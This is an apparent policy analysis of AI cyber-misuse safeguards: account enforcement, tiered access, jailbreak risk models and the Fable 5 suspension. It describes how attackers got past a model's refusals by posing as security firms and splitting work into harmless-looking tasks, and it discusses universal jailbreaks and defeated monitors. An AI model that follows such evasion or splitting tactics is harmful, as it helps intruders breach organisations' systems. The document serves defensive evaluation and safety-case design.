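Defenders have good reasons to keep their sessions private, since these may contain unpatched flaws in a client's software. In autumn 2026, OpenAI told members of Daybreak Blue, one of its restricted tiers, that it would use sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", including to strengthen safeguards against misuse, even if they had chosen not to share data. This angered some users, who feared that OpenAI would train competing products on their work. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*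 (2026) reports that Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, clarified that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only for safety. That division is sensible because reviewers most need to be able to examine activity on accounts with fewer automatic restrictions.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

A real espionage campaign gives some idea of how enforcement works against a capable attacker. Anthropic described it in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

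The attackers got past the model's refusals by pretending to work for security firms and by giving it small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations. By then the attackers had broken into a few of their targets.

Anthropic concluded that the sustained activity eventually exposed the group, which supports the case for monitoring accounts over time. But the pretence had worked long enough for the group to launch its attacks. Whether enforcement succeeded depends on the harm it was meant to prevent. A few cases of espionage may fall well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but a group trying to damage a power grid might have had just as much time before being detected.

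The case also predates the safeguards Anthropic introduced with Fable 5, so nobody can use it to estimate how quickly the company would catch a similar group now. It doesn't indicate how many other campaigns went unnoticed either, because a developer can describe only the ones it found.

### Published figures and better tests

Published enforcement figures have the same gap. OpenAI's October 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* counted more than 40 networks the company had disrupted since February 2024, including influence operations and scams as well as hacking. OpenAI also reported a rise in attempted misuse when it released GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. The rise could reflect more attackers or better detection by OpenAI.

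A developer can double its bans by lowering the threshold for banning accounts, without stopping any more attackers. To judge enforcement, a reviewer needs to know how long malicious accounts stayed active, what their users obtained in that time, how many bans were mistaken, and how many banned users came back. The reviewer also needs an estimate of how many malicious accounts the developer never found, which is the hardest figure to get.

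Planted accounts can supply part of the evidence on how well account enforcement works. Red-teamers would open ordinary accounts without telling the reviewers and run staged campaigns against test networks over several weeks. Some would behave like careless beginners, while others would split their work between accounts, invent a cover story as GTG-1002 did, or return under a new name after a ban. The developer would record when each campaign was first flagged, when a person first reviewed it and when access was restricted, along with how far the attack had got by each date.

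The test also needs enough planted campaigns to rule out a high miss rate. If enforcement stopped all 20 campaigns in a test in time, it could still miss up to 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14).

### OpenAI's levels of access

Enforcement starts after a user has the model, while restricted access is meant to decide beforehand who gets the riskier capabilities. OpenAI began in February 2026 with an identity-based pilot programme, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

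At first, only frequent users of GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber capabilities had to verify their identity. OpenAI later added more permissive models and stricter conditions. By June it had released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, as OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced. In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

| Access | Who gets it | What OpenAI checks | What it unlocks |
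|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber, February 2026 | Companies and individuals doing legitimate security work | Identity | Continued high-risk dual-use work with GPT-5.3-Codex, such as penetration testing and taking malware apart |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version June 2026 | Specialists doing authorised work | Identity, with stronger verification and account controls than for Trusted Access | A more permissive model for red-teaming, penetration testing and controlled tests of exploits |
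| Daybreak Blue, August 2026 | Approved defenders | Identity, account security and a legal declaration about authorised use | General-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level safeguards that screen cyber requests |
| Daybreak Red, August 2026 | Approved teams that develop exploits or do advanced vulnerability research | The same types of check as for Blue | GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer high-risk requests |
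| GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Additional identity and account security requirements | A specialised version of Astra that OpenAI rates as Critical |

OpenAI continues to monitor users at all these levels and can remove their access if they break its rules. The February programme, for instance, still prohibited stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission.

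The difference between Blue and Red is larger than the table suggests. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company reports how often each model completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
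| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

A criminal who got into Blue would gain almost nothing by making these requests directly, because Sol itself still refuses them. But jailbreaking would be easier, because he would have to get past only Sol, not the classifiers too, and Sol alone refused only 59% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak prompts.

An attacker in Red would rarely need a jailbreak. One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a Mac program that avoids the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies, which a thief could use to enter someone's online accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request, while the older GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of Sol refused. The safeguard argument for Red therefore depends mostly on admitting the right people and watching what they do.

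### Stronger controls for GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI added controls to GPT-6 Cyber that apply after a customer is admitted. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that these include monitoring for actions outside the user's authorisation, protection against stolen credentials and checks that block some high-risk help. The blocks apply particularly to critical infrastructure such as power plants and water systems. Enter.co's *GPT-6 Cyber* reports that, by default, customers can connect only from network addresses on an approved list. It names Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Perplexity and Mozilla among the first customers.

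OpenAI tested its protections with Dragos, an industrial security company. In a controlled lab, they gave Daybreak Red models requests that progressed from exploring a network to extracting sensitive data and taking unauthorised control of devices. This is a better test of restricted access than a list of unrelated prompts because it follows an attack as it develops. To use it as evidence, a reviewer needs to know at which step the protections intervened and how often they interrupted legitimate tests.

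In a test that OpenAI based on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting a service outside its assigned scope 99.93% of the time without special safety instructions, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Staying in scope protects an honest customer from accidents. It gives much less protection against a dishonest customer, who can tell the model that the victim's network is in scope, so the result should not be taken as evidence about misuse.

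OpenAI planned to open GPT-6 Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers within weeks. Evidence from the first group may not apply to the larger one, because the first group was made up of well-known security companies, which have reputations to protect and staff who guard their accounts. OpenAI should therefore repeat its assessment at each expansion, even if the model and its monitors stay the same.

### Restricted access at Anthropic and Google

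Anthropic restricted its strongest cyber models mainly by choosing which organisations could use them. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced in April, it gave Mythos Preview to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source code. In June, Anthropic again gave only a small number of partners access to the less restricted Mythos 5.

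A short list of chosen partners is easier to vet and watch than a programme that anyone can apply to join, but it leaves out small companies and independent researchers who may be just as trustworthy. Someone must still decide which employees at each partner should have access. Apple and Microsoft each employ far more people than would ever need Mythos Preview, so the number of partners is a poor measure of how many people can misuse it.

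Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Google made only a limited release of Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, and withheld it from the public for the time being. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released Astra widely but kept its most advanced cyber features for a small group. Google's approach relies less on classifiers because most attackers cannot send the model a request. But a limited release is not evidence of safety by itself. Google would need to show how it chose the recipients, which of their staff can use the model, and whether the safeguards it intends for the public also apply to them.

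### What a check on users has to prove

An identity check can confirm that a passport is genuine and belongs to the applicant, but not that the applicant will only attack systems they have permission to test. OpenAI accepts that a malicious user might gain trusted access and that the company it hires to verify identities might make mistakes. It does not publish how often either happens.

Developers could partly test restricted access by sending in fake applicants, some with forged documents and others with real identities and invented jobs. The system would have to reject about 300 in a row for developers to conclude, with 95% confidence, that it admits fewer than 1% of similar applicants. They should also count how many legitimate defenders it turns away.

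Even perfect vetting does not protect against stolen accounts. The Vanguard USA reports that, according to OpenAI, "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. If 5,000 people had access and each had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of having their account stolen, attackers would take over five accounts a year on average, and the chance that they got none in a given year would be less than 1%.

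OpenAI responded by requiring individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys from 1 September 2026. Users need these small devices to sign in, so a stolen password is not enough. The keys protect less if an attacker takes over a computer where the user is already signed in. Restricting GPT-6 Cyber to approved network addresses stops an attacker from using stolen credentials elsewhere, but not from inside the customer's network. Red-teamers should test both situations, starting with a compromised customer computer.

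An insider is even harder to detect, because he has a real identity, his own security key and an approved address. If his employer has told the developer which systems he may test, the developer can check his activity against them. A legal declaration may discourage him from attacking somebody else, but it won't alert the developer if he does. A useful test would have an approved employee attack a planted target outside his assignment and measure how long it took the developer or the employer to notice.

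Banned users can also return with a false identity, or through a friend or a reseller. OpenAI lists the failure of its controls against this as a remaining risk. It should therefore report how many banned accounts it later links to people it had already banned, although that number will omit those it did not recognise.

Unauthorised users have reportedly accessed a restricted cyber model at least once. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They reportedly guessed where to find the model online and used access that one of them had through work for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a third-party vendor's environment.

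The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking, so the case does not show how much damage such access could do. But better checks on the Glasswing partners would not have stopped people who came in through a contractor. A developer that relies on restricted access needs to list every route to the model, including its own staff, contractors and cloud providers, and have red-teamers try each one.

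## Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Tests of safeguards produce different kinds of results, such as the 10 hours AISI needed to find a jailbreak or the 77.8% of hard prompts that OpenAI's monitor caught. To decide whether to release a model, a developer has to combine these results into an estimate of how many attackers would still succeed with every barrier in place and how much damage they would do, then judge whether that damage is acceptable.

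### A simple case

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to carry out a certain kind of attack. 1% of them succeed without the model, and 5% succeed with unrestricted use of it. The safeguards lead 70% of them to give up on the model, and account enforcement bans 20% of the rest in time. Those who give up or lose their accounts still attempt the attack without the model.

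| Situation | Attackers who keep using the model | Successes with the model | Successes without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Unprotected model | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Model with safeguards | 240 | 12 | 7.6 | about 20 |
| Model with safeguards, after a public jailbreak | 640 | 32 | 3.6 | about 36 |

In the last row, only 20% of attackers give up, because anyone can copy the jailbreak. For *N* attackers, let *u* be the success rate without the model, *m* the rate with it, *g* the share who give up and *b* the share of the rest who are banned in time. Then:

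total successes = *N* × [*u* + (*m* − *u*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *b*)]

The unprotected model adds 40 successes to the 10 that would happen anyway, and the safeguards prevent 76% of those 40. After the jailbreak they prevent only 36%, although the model and the ban rate have not changed.

Before the jailbreak, the safeguarded model still leads to about ten extra successes a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage each success does. If each does $1 million of damage on average, the model adds about $10 million of damage a year, and if each does $1 billion, it adds about $10 billion.

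Two of the assumptions favour the developer. Attackers who persist are probably more skilled than those who give up, and if they succeeded 10% of the time with the model, about 32 attackers in total would succeed instead of 20. A useful new tool may also attract more attackers. If 2,000 people tried, about 39 would succeed, nearly four times as many as without the model.

### Turning effort into expected harm

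The share of attackers who give up is a guess in this example. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could base that share on red-teaming. The paper's hypothetical developer has a model that could help people cause large-scale harm, and claims that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a set threshold.

Experts write a set of requests that an attacker would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the safeguarded model to answer them, in any order and any wording, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). This produces a curve for each red-teamer that shows how the number of requests fulfilled grows with the time spent evading safeguards. Real bans would interrupt the tests, so the developer instead tells red-teamers when they would have lost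 an account and adds the time needed to get a new one to their total. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get around the identity checks.

The estimate will be too low if real attackers are better than the red-teamers at evading safeguards. Clymer and colleagues would therefore hire people with a record of doing so, pay them bonuses for success, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer.

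An uplift model then converts time into harm, using seven inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| *D* | Average damage per success | Expert judgement |
| *f*(*t*) | How much time attackers are willing to spend | Expert judgement |
| *p*_none(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* without the model | Expert judgement |
| *p*_pre(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with the unprotected model | Expert judgement and capability tests |
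| *Q* | Requests an attacker makes per day with the unprotected model | Expert judgement and capability tests |
| *E*(*r*) | Extra time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards | Red-teaming |

The risk in any situation is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success:

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the model and once for the safeguarded model, and the difference is the uplift. (The paper's printed equation for the first case uses the success curve of the unprotected model, apparently by mistake.) To get the success curve for the safeguarded model, *p*_post, the developer takes the curve for the unprotected model and adds the time spent on evasion:

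*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

For example, suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use three a day. With the unprotected model, he needs 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, he needs 60 days to have the same chance of success, and an attacker willing to spend only a month will give up before then.

When the attacker has to spend those 40 days also matters. If each answer takes about the same effort, he gets as much help in 90 days as the unprotected model would give him in 30. If he spends the first 40 days finding a universal jailbreak and can then ask freely, he gets 50 days' worth of help, and anyone who downloads his jailbreak gets the full 90 days' worth.

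Taken literally, the equation can underestimate risk because it assumes that an attacker never stops trying to use the model. With very strong safeguards, his calculated chance of success would fall below his chance without the model. A developer should therefore use the no-model chance wherever it is higher, as the simple case does for attackers who give up.

After release, the developer keeps the risk estimate up to date through monitoring. Red-teamers continue to attack the safeguards and may use jailbreaks that others post online or sell on black markets. If the estimated risk is rising toward the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

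Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is fast enough by simulating a release in which novices start their attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In the simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so the developer would have had time to respond. They describe the one-month limit as arbitrary, and the three-month result also depends on the settings they chose.

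### Inputs that are hard to know for cyberattacks

Parts of the paper's example refer to novices developing pathogens. The attackers have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they need at least two weeks to succeed. That gives the developer time to react, but cyberattacks can be much faster. Astra needed 41 hours in total to develop a working attack on the current release of a hardened browser, and a criminal who obtained such an attack through a jailbreak could use it the same day. Clymer and colleagues accept that a developer probably could not update its safeguards in time to stop harm this fast, and they leave the problem open.

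Other assumptions also fit cyberattacks poorly:

- **Effort.** The model counts the attacker's time, but a program can retry a jailbreak all night while the attacker sleeps.
- **Independent attempts.** One person can sell the same exploit to many others, so their attacks may all succeed together.
- **Requests per day.** An AI agent that works on its own can make use of far more answers in a day than a novice in a laboratory.
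- **Representative requests.** There are many ways to attack a computer, and no set of test requests covers them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work, since an attacker who cannot get help with those probably cannot get help with others.

The number of attackers and the damage they do are even harder to estimate. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* describes risk models for nine cyber scenarios. The models separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could bring in new attackers or let existing ones attack more often. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) reports a study in which nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change each factor in one such model, discussed their differences and estimated again. They disagreed much more about the number of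 attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage than about the other factors. Because the model multiplies its inputs, a tenfold disagreement about the number of attackers becomes a tenfold disagreement about the total risk, even if the red-teaming was careful.

Experts can still give useful estimates for a narrow scenario. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits, worms that damage data would plausibly cause billions of dollars in additional losses a year. GovAI also surveyed security experts and forecasters in 2025. When respondents assumed the capability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total annual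 damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

A developer can reduce its dependence on such guesses by reporting the share of the added risk that its safeguards remove. In the simple case this is 76%, whatever the number of attackers or the damage per attack. The percentage lets a reader compare two sets of safeguards, but it cannot show that the remaining 24% is acceptable. That still requires an estimate of the total added risk, which the developer should give as a range. Clymer and colleagues call their own uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They also warn that choosing the most pessimistic value for every input may produce enough false alarms to burden companies unnecessarily.

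### Why separate results cannot simply be multiplied

A developer might test each barrier separately and multiply the results. Suppose attackers get past each of three barriers 10% of the time. Multiplying gives:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

By this calculation, one attacker in 1,000 gets through. But the calculation is valid only if attackers who get past one barrier are no more likely than others to get past the next. Suppose instead that those who pass the first barrier have an 80% chance at the second, and those who pass both have a 50% chance at the third:

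0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04

Now 40 attackers in 1,000 get through. Testing each barrier separately cannot distinguish these two situations, because the overall pass rate at each barrier could be 10% in both.

The true figure could be as high as 10% if 100 of the 1,000 attackers were experts who could get past every barrier and the other 900 could get past none. Adding a fourth barrier that stopped the same 900 people would make the multiplied figure ten times lower without stopping any more attackers.

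The simple case avoids this mistake because it uses the ban rate among attackers who did not give up, which is 20%. If the developer had measured the rate among all misusers, including careless beginners, it might have found 60% and predicted about 15 successes instead of 20. The developer can measure the right rate by having red-teamers who defeat the first barrier continue to the second, with account enforcement running.

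### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

OpenAI's public argument for GPT-5.3-Codex contains no estimate of how many attackers would succeed. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For each plausible route to severe harm, OpenAI commits to choosing safeguards, a way to measure how well each one works, and how effective each must be. The Safety Advisory Group considers the results of these measurements together with the model's abilities, the threat model, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes.

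The framework therefore allows for numerical targets for individual safeguards, but not for the total risk. In the system card, OpenAI gives a target for the fast classifier, but none for the reasoning model, the red-teaming or account enforcement. It also does not report three measurements that the framework suggests: how quickly OpenAI fixes a newly discovered jailbreak, how quickly its human reviewers act, and how many accounts red-teamers can create undetected.

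OpenAI defines severe harm but does not say how unlikely it has to be. An attack that would cause $200 billion of damage has an expected loss of $2 billion a year if its annual probability is 1%, and $2 million a year if its annual probability is 0.001%. The words "sufficiently minimize" leave unclear whether OpenAI would accept both risks or only the smaller one.

A numerical limit could give a false impression of precision, because experts disagree so much about the inputs. But a developer that publishes a limit and a wide range shows readers which inputs matter and where they might disagree. AISI similarly argues for setting thresholds on measured safeguard effectiveness, because this would make release decisions transparent.

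### OpenAI's grounds for releasing GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI accepted that somebody might discover another universal jailbreak after release. It gave three main reasons for considering this risk sufficiently minimized, and each corresponds to a part of the simple case.

1. **Jailbreaks will be hard to find.** This would increase the share of attackers who give up. But AISI had found one in about 10 hours, and it consisted of a single message. An attacker who obtains such a jailbreak only has to paste it in and retry, without conducting a long conversation.
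2. **Monitoring and enforcement will still apply to users who succeed.** This is the share of persistent attackers who are banned in time. OpenAI did not measure it, and since enforcement relies on flags from the monitor that the jailbreak defeats, the share could be low.
3. **OpenAI expects to find and fix public jailbreaks.** It runs a bug bounty, which pays people who report them, and a programme for rapid repairs. This limits how long a public jailbreak remains useful, but a criminal group that finds one can keep it secret.

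OpenAI also decided that the jailbreaks its own red-teamers had found were "not blocking", meaning they were not a reason to delay the release. It based this on the nature of the jailbreaks and the depth of its other safeguards, but did not describe either in enough detail for an outsider to check.

These reasons support the claim that the safeguards make attacks slower and riskier for the attacker, but they don't establish how much risk remains. OpenAI also accepted the release because it doubted that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High. If the model gave attackers little help, even weak safeguards would leave little added risk. But that is an inability argument, and OpenAI had just concluded that it could no longer rely on one. A developer that wants to use such doubts should include them openly, for example by calculating the remaining risk both if the model is High and if it is not.

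### Six remaining risks

OpenAI lists six areas of residual risk but does not rank them or estimate their size. The table shows how each would affect the simple case and what a developer could measure to estimate it.

| Residual risk | Effect on the estimate | Useful measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered universal jailbreaks | Fewer attackers give up | Time skilled teams need to break the released version |
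| Limited precision of the monitor | Bans come later, because reviewers have more false alarms to check | Time from first misuse to restriction |
| Malicious users with trusted access | Some attackers face fewer barriers | Share of fake applicants admitted |
| Failures in identifying users and recognising banned ones | Bans delay attackers instead of stopping them | Time and money needed to get a new account |
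| Grey areas in the policy | Some harmful help does not count as a failure | Share of cases on which experts disagree |
| Attacks split into harmless-looking steps | Attackers benefit from help that OpenAI permits | Success of red-teamers who use only permitted answers |

The last of these is the hardest to include, because improving the existing safeguards does not reduce it. OpenAI trains the model to help fully with low-risk dual-use requests. Without using a jailbreak or defeating any barrier, an attacker could ask it to explain a network protocol, tidy up a scanning script and summarise an industrial controller's documentation, then do the few prohibited steps himself or with another model.

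In the simple case, suppose permitted help alone raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%. Even if the safeguards blocked every prohibited answer, 20 of the 1,000 attackers would succeed, as many as with the imperfect safeguards in the original example. A better classifier would not lower that number unless the developer also changed its policy.

The tests Clymer and colleagues propose would reveal part of this risk. Their red-teamers may break a harmful request into smaller questions and assemble the answers, so the developer can see whether the monitor notices. But the set of test requests would miss a campaign in which the attacker never needs the answer to a harmful request. To measure the risk from such campaigns, a developer could ask two groups of testers to carry out the same staged attack, let only one group use the safeguarded model, without jailbreaks, and compare how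 far each group gets.

### The argument for Astra

OpenAI applied the same standard to Astra, although it had rated the model Critical. Two days before the release, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", again without giving a numerical limit. In the system card, OpenAI reported that its leadership had found the safeguards "sufficient for Astra's public launch".

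The threat model in Astra's card is more specific than the one for GPT-5.3-Codex. It names three catastrophic scenarios:

- an exploit for a widely used system that can spread by itself
- disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure
- a major intrusion into international financial systems, with losses of several billion dollars

For each of the three scenarios, OpenAI assessed whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort that an attack takes, both for well-funded groups and for smaller operations. An uplift model is meant to provide these assessments, and making them for defined scenarios is more useful than a general statement about cyber risk. The third scenario involves a loss of several billion dollars, far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so readers need to know whether OpenAI was trying to prevent smaller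 disasters too.

OpenAI's threat model now includes attacks that combine harmless-looking, permitted steps across different sessions, accounts, products and tools. OpenAI has given its monitors more context for users it considers high-risk, so that they can catch misuse spread over several conversations. This helps against attackers who have already attracted attention, but it may do little against those who split up their work so well that OpenAI never considers them high-risk.

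### Who reviews the argument

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is the main internal reviewer. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one year at a time and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk. He can decide without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

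This arrangement brings expertise into the decision, but the reviewers owe their positions to the people whose decision they review. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, though the framework does not require it to.

The group's main evidence on the safeguards is the Safeguards Report, which OpenAI does not publish. The system cards contain summaries that leave out details, such as information that could help attackers. OpenAI can reasonably withhold a working jailbreak or a description of what the monitor tends to miss. But it could publish how much risk it is willing to accept and the range of its estimates without making its safeguards easier to defeat.

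Government testers see more than the public does. CAISI and AISI both tested GPT-5.3-Codex before its release, but OpenAI does not describe either as reviewing the Safeguards Report or judging the remaining risk. AISI used a jailbreak to show that the monitor could be beaten, and OpenAI was the one that decided this was acceptable.

Outside evaluators may get a larger role. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. How much this improves the review will depend on the terms. Evaluators who can only run tests will add to the evidence, as government testers already do. But to judge the whole argument, they would need to read the full Safeguards Report, see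 both failed and successful tests, and be free to publish their conclusion if they disagree with the company.

More reviewers will not help if the argument is poorly constructed. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They relate this to an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. In their view, making a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risk throughout development. OpenAI's handling of Astra was more than a paper exercise in at least one respect, because the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

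Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber inability template of Goemans and colleagues for supporting a claim with evidence without arguing why that evidence is enough. The safeguard case by Clymer and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it supports several of its most important claims, including that the test requests are representative and the uplift inputs conservative, with only the words "expert assessment". A developer that follows this example should record which experts it asked, what they saw and how they reached their conclusion, so that a reviewer can challenge the conclusion.

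According to Feakins and colleagues, risk management in safety engineering normally includes identifying hazards, controlling and monitoring them, and setting an acceptable level of risk. OpenAI's framework covers the hazards and controls in detail, but it leaves the acceptable level to the judgement of the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership each time they consider a release.

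## Keeping the argument valid after release

Developers judge the remaining risk when they release a model, but the facts behind that judgement can change suddenly even if the model doesn't. In the simple case above, the safeguards prevented 76% of added attacks, but only 36% once one jailbreak became public. A developer therefore has to keep looking for jailbreaks after release, repair and retest its safeguards, and decide in advance what would make it restrict or withdraw the model. Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it, amid a dispute over how much one reported bypass mattered.

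### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It received a US export control directive covering both models at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive required the company to block access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

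*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes a series of tense calls that Friday between Dario Amodei and administration officials. The later talks were more technical. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, spoke several times over the weekend with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. One of its sources credited Brown's technical expertise, which let him go line by line through the models' behaviour under stress with government specialists.

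On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, with a new classifier. OpenAI was not privy to these negotiations, and on 3 July it was still holding back GPT-5.6 while it had daily technical discussions about the release.

### Two accounts of the government's reasons

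Anthropic said the directive cited national security without giving details. The company understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, but had received only verbal evidence and had to infer which report the officials meant. It later named the Amazon researchers' report.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) gives a different reason: officials suspected a group linked to China had accessed Mythos 5.

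A ban on foreign nationals is an odd response to a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American. A jailbreak of Fable 5 also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since the partners who had Mythos 5 could use its cyber abilities without one. Suspected Chinese access would explain both features of the order better, although officials may just have worried about the model that the two products share. Anthropic was also already in conflict with the government, having sued the Pentagon in March after being labelled a national security threat, according to the Miami Herald.

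### Anthropic's reply and the reactions

Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, despite long testing before its launch, and that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks. It argued that governments would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if they recalled models over such jailbreaks. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

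Anthropic also argued that the bypass had given the researchers nothing new, because weaker models could do the same work. It tried eight models, and all of them produced the exploit code in Amazon's report. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's own small models.

This second argument is stronger. A jailbreak does not have to be universal to be dangerous, since one exploit for a widely used system could do great damage. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with other models addressed what an attacker would gain, but it covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. It therefore shows what the researchers obtained, not what someone else could obtain with the same method against a harder target.

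Anthropic's description of the finding also changed. On 12 June it described a demonstration that identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It first mentioned the exploit code on 30 June. The company may not have had all the evidence at first, but anyone who relied on the 12 June statement would have underestimated what the model had done.

Outside observers drew wider lessons. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* refers to an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak" and treats the episode as one sign of how high the stakes of disclosure have become. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, written for security practitioners, describes the common scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic proposed when announcing the return as the most significant development. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from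 the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality.

### Evidence that would have settled the dispute

Anthropic and the government needed to know whether the bypass unlocked abilities that only a model like Mythos 5 has. They could have measured this directly by comparing the two products. Testers would take 100 software flaws of varying difficulty, none of them in the models' training data, and count how many each of three systems finds: Mythos 5 (*M*), the best widely available weaker model (*W*), and Fable 5 with the bypass (*J*). The share of the additional ability that the bypass unlocks is then:

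(*J* − *W*) / (*M* − *W*)

Suppose Mythos 5 finds 60 of the flaws and the weaker model finds 20. If Fable 5 with the bypass finds 22, it has closed 5% of the gap between them, which is too little to distinguish from chance. If it finds 50, it has closed 75% of the gap, and Anthropic's reply fails even if weaker models can reproduce everything in Amazon's report. The testers would need to repeat the test for writing exploits, since a bypass that works for one skill may not work for the other.

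They would also have to record which model answered each request. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not readily tell which model was answering. If some of the 22 answers came from Opus 4.8, the test would partly measure the wrong model. CAISI, which was already testing Fable 5's safeguards, could have run the comparison.

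Anthropic could have searched its records to show both sides whether attackers were already using the bypass or whether it existed only in a researchers' report. The company requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, so on 12 June it should still have had every session from the three days since launch.

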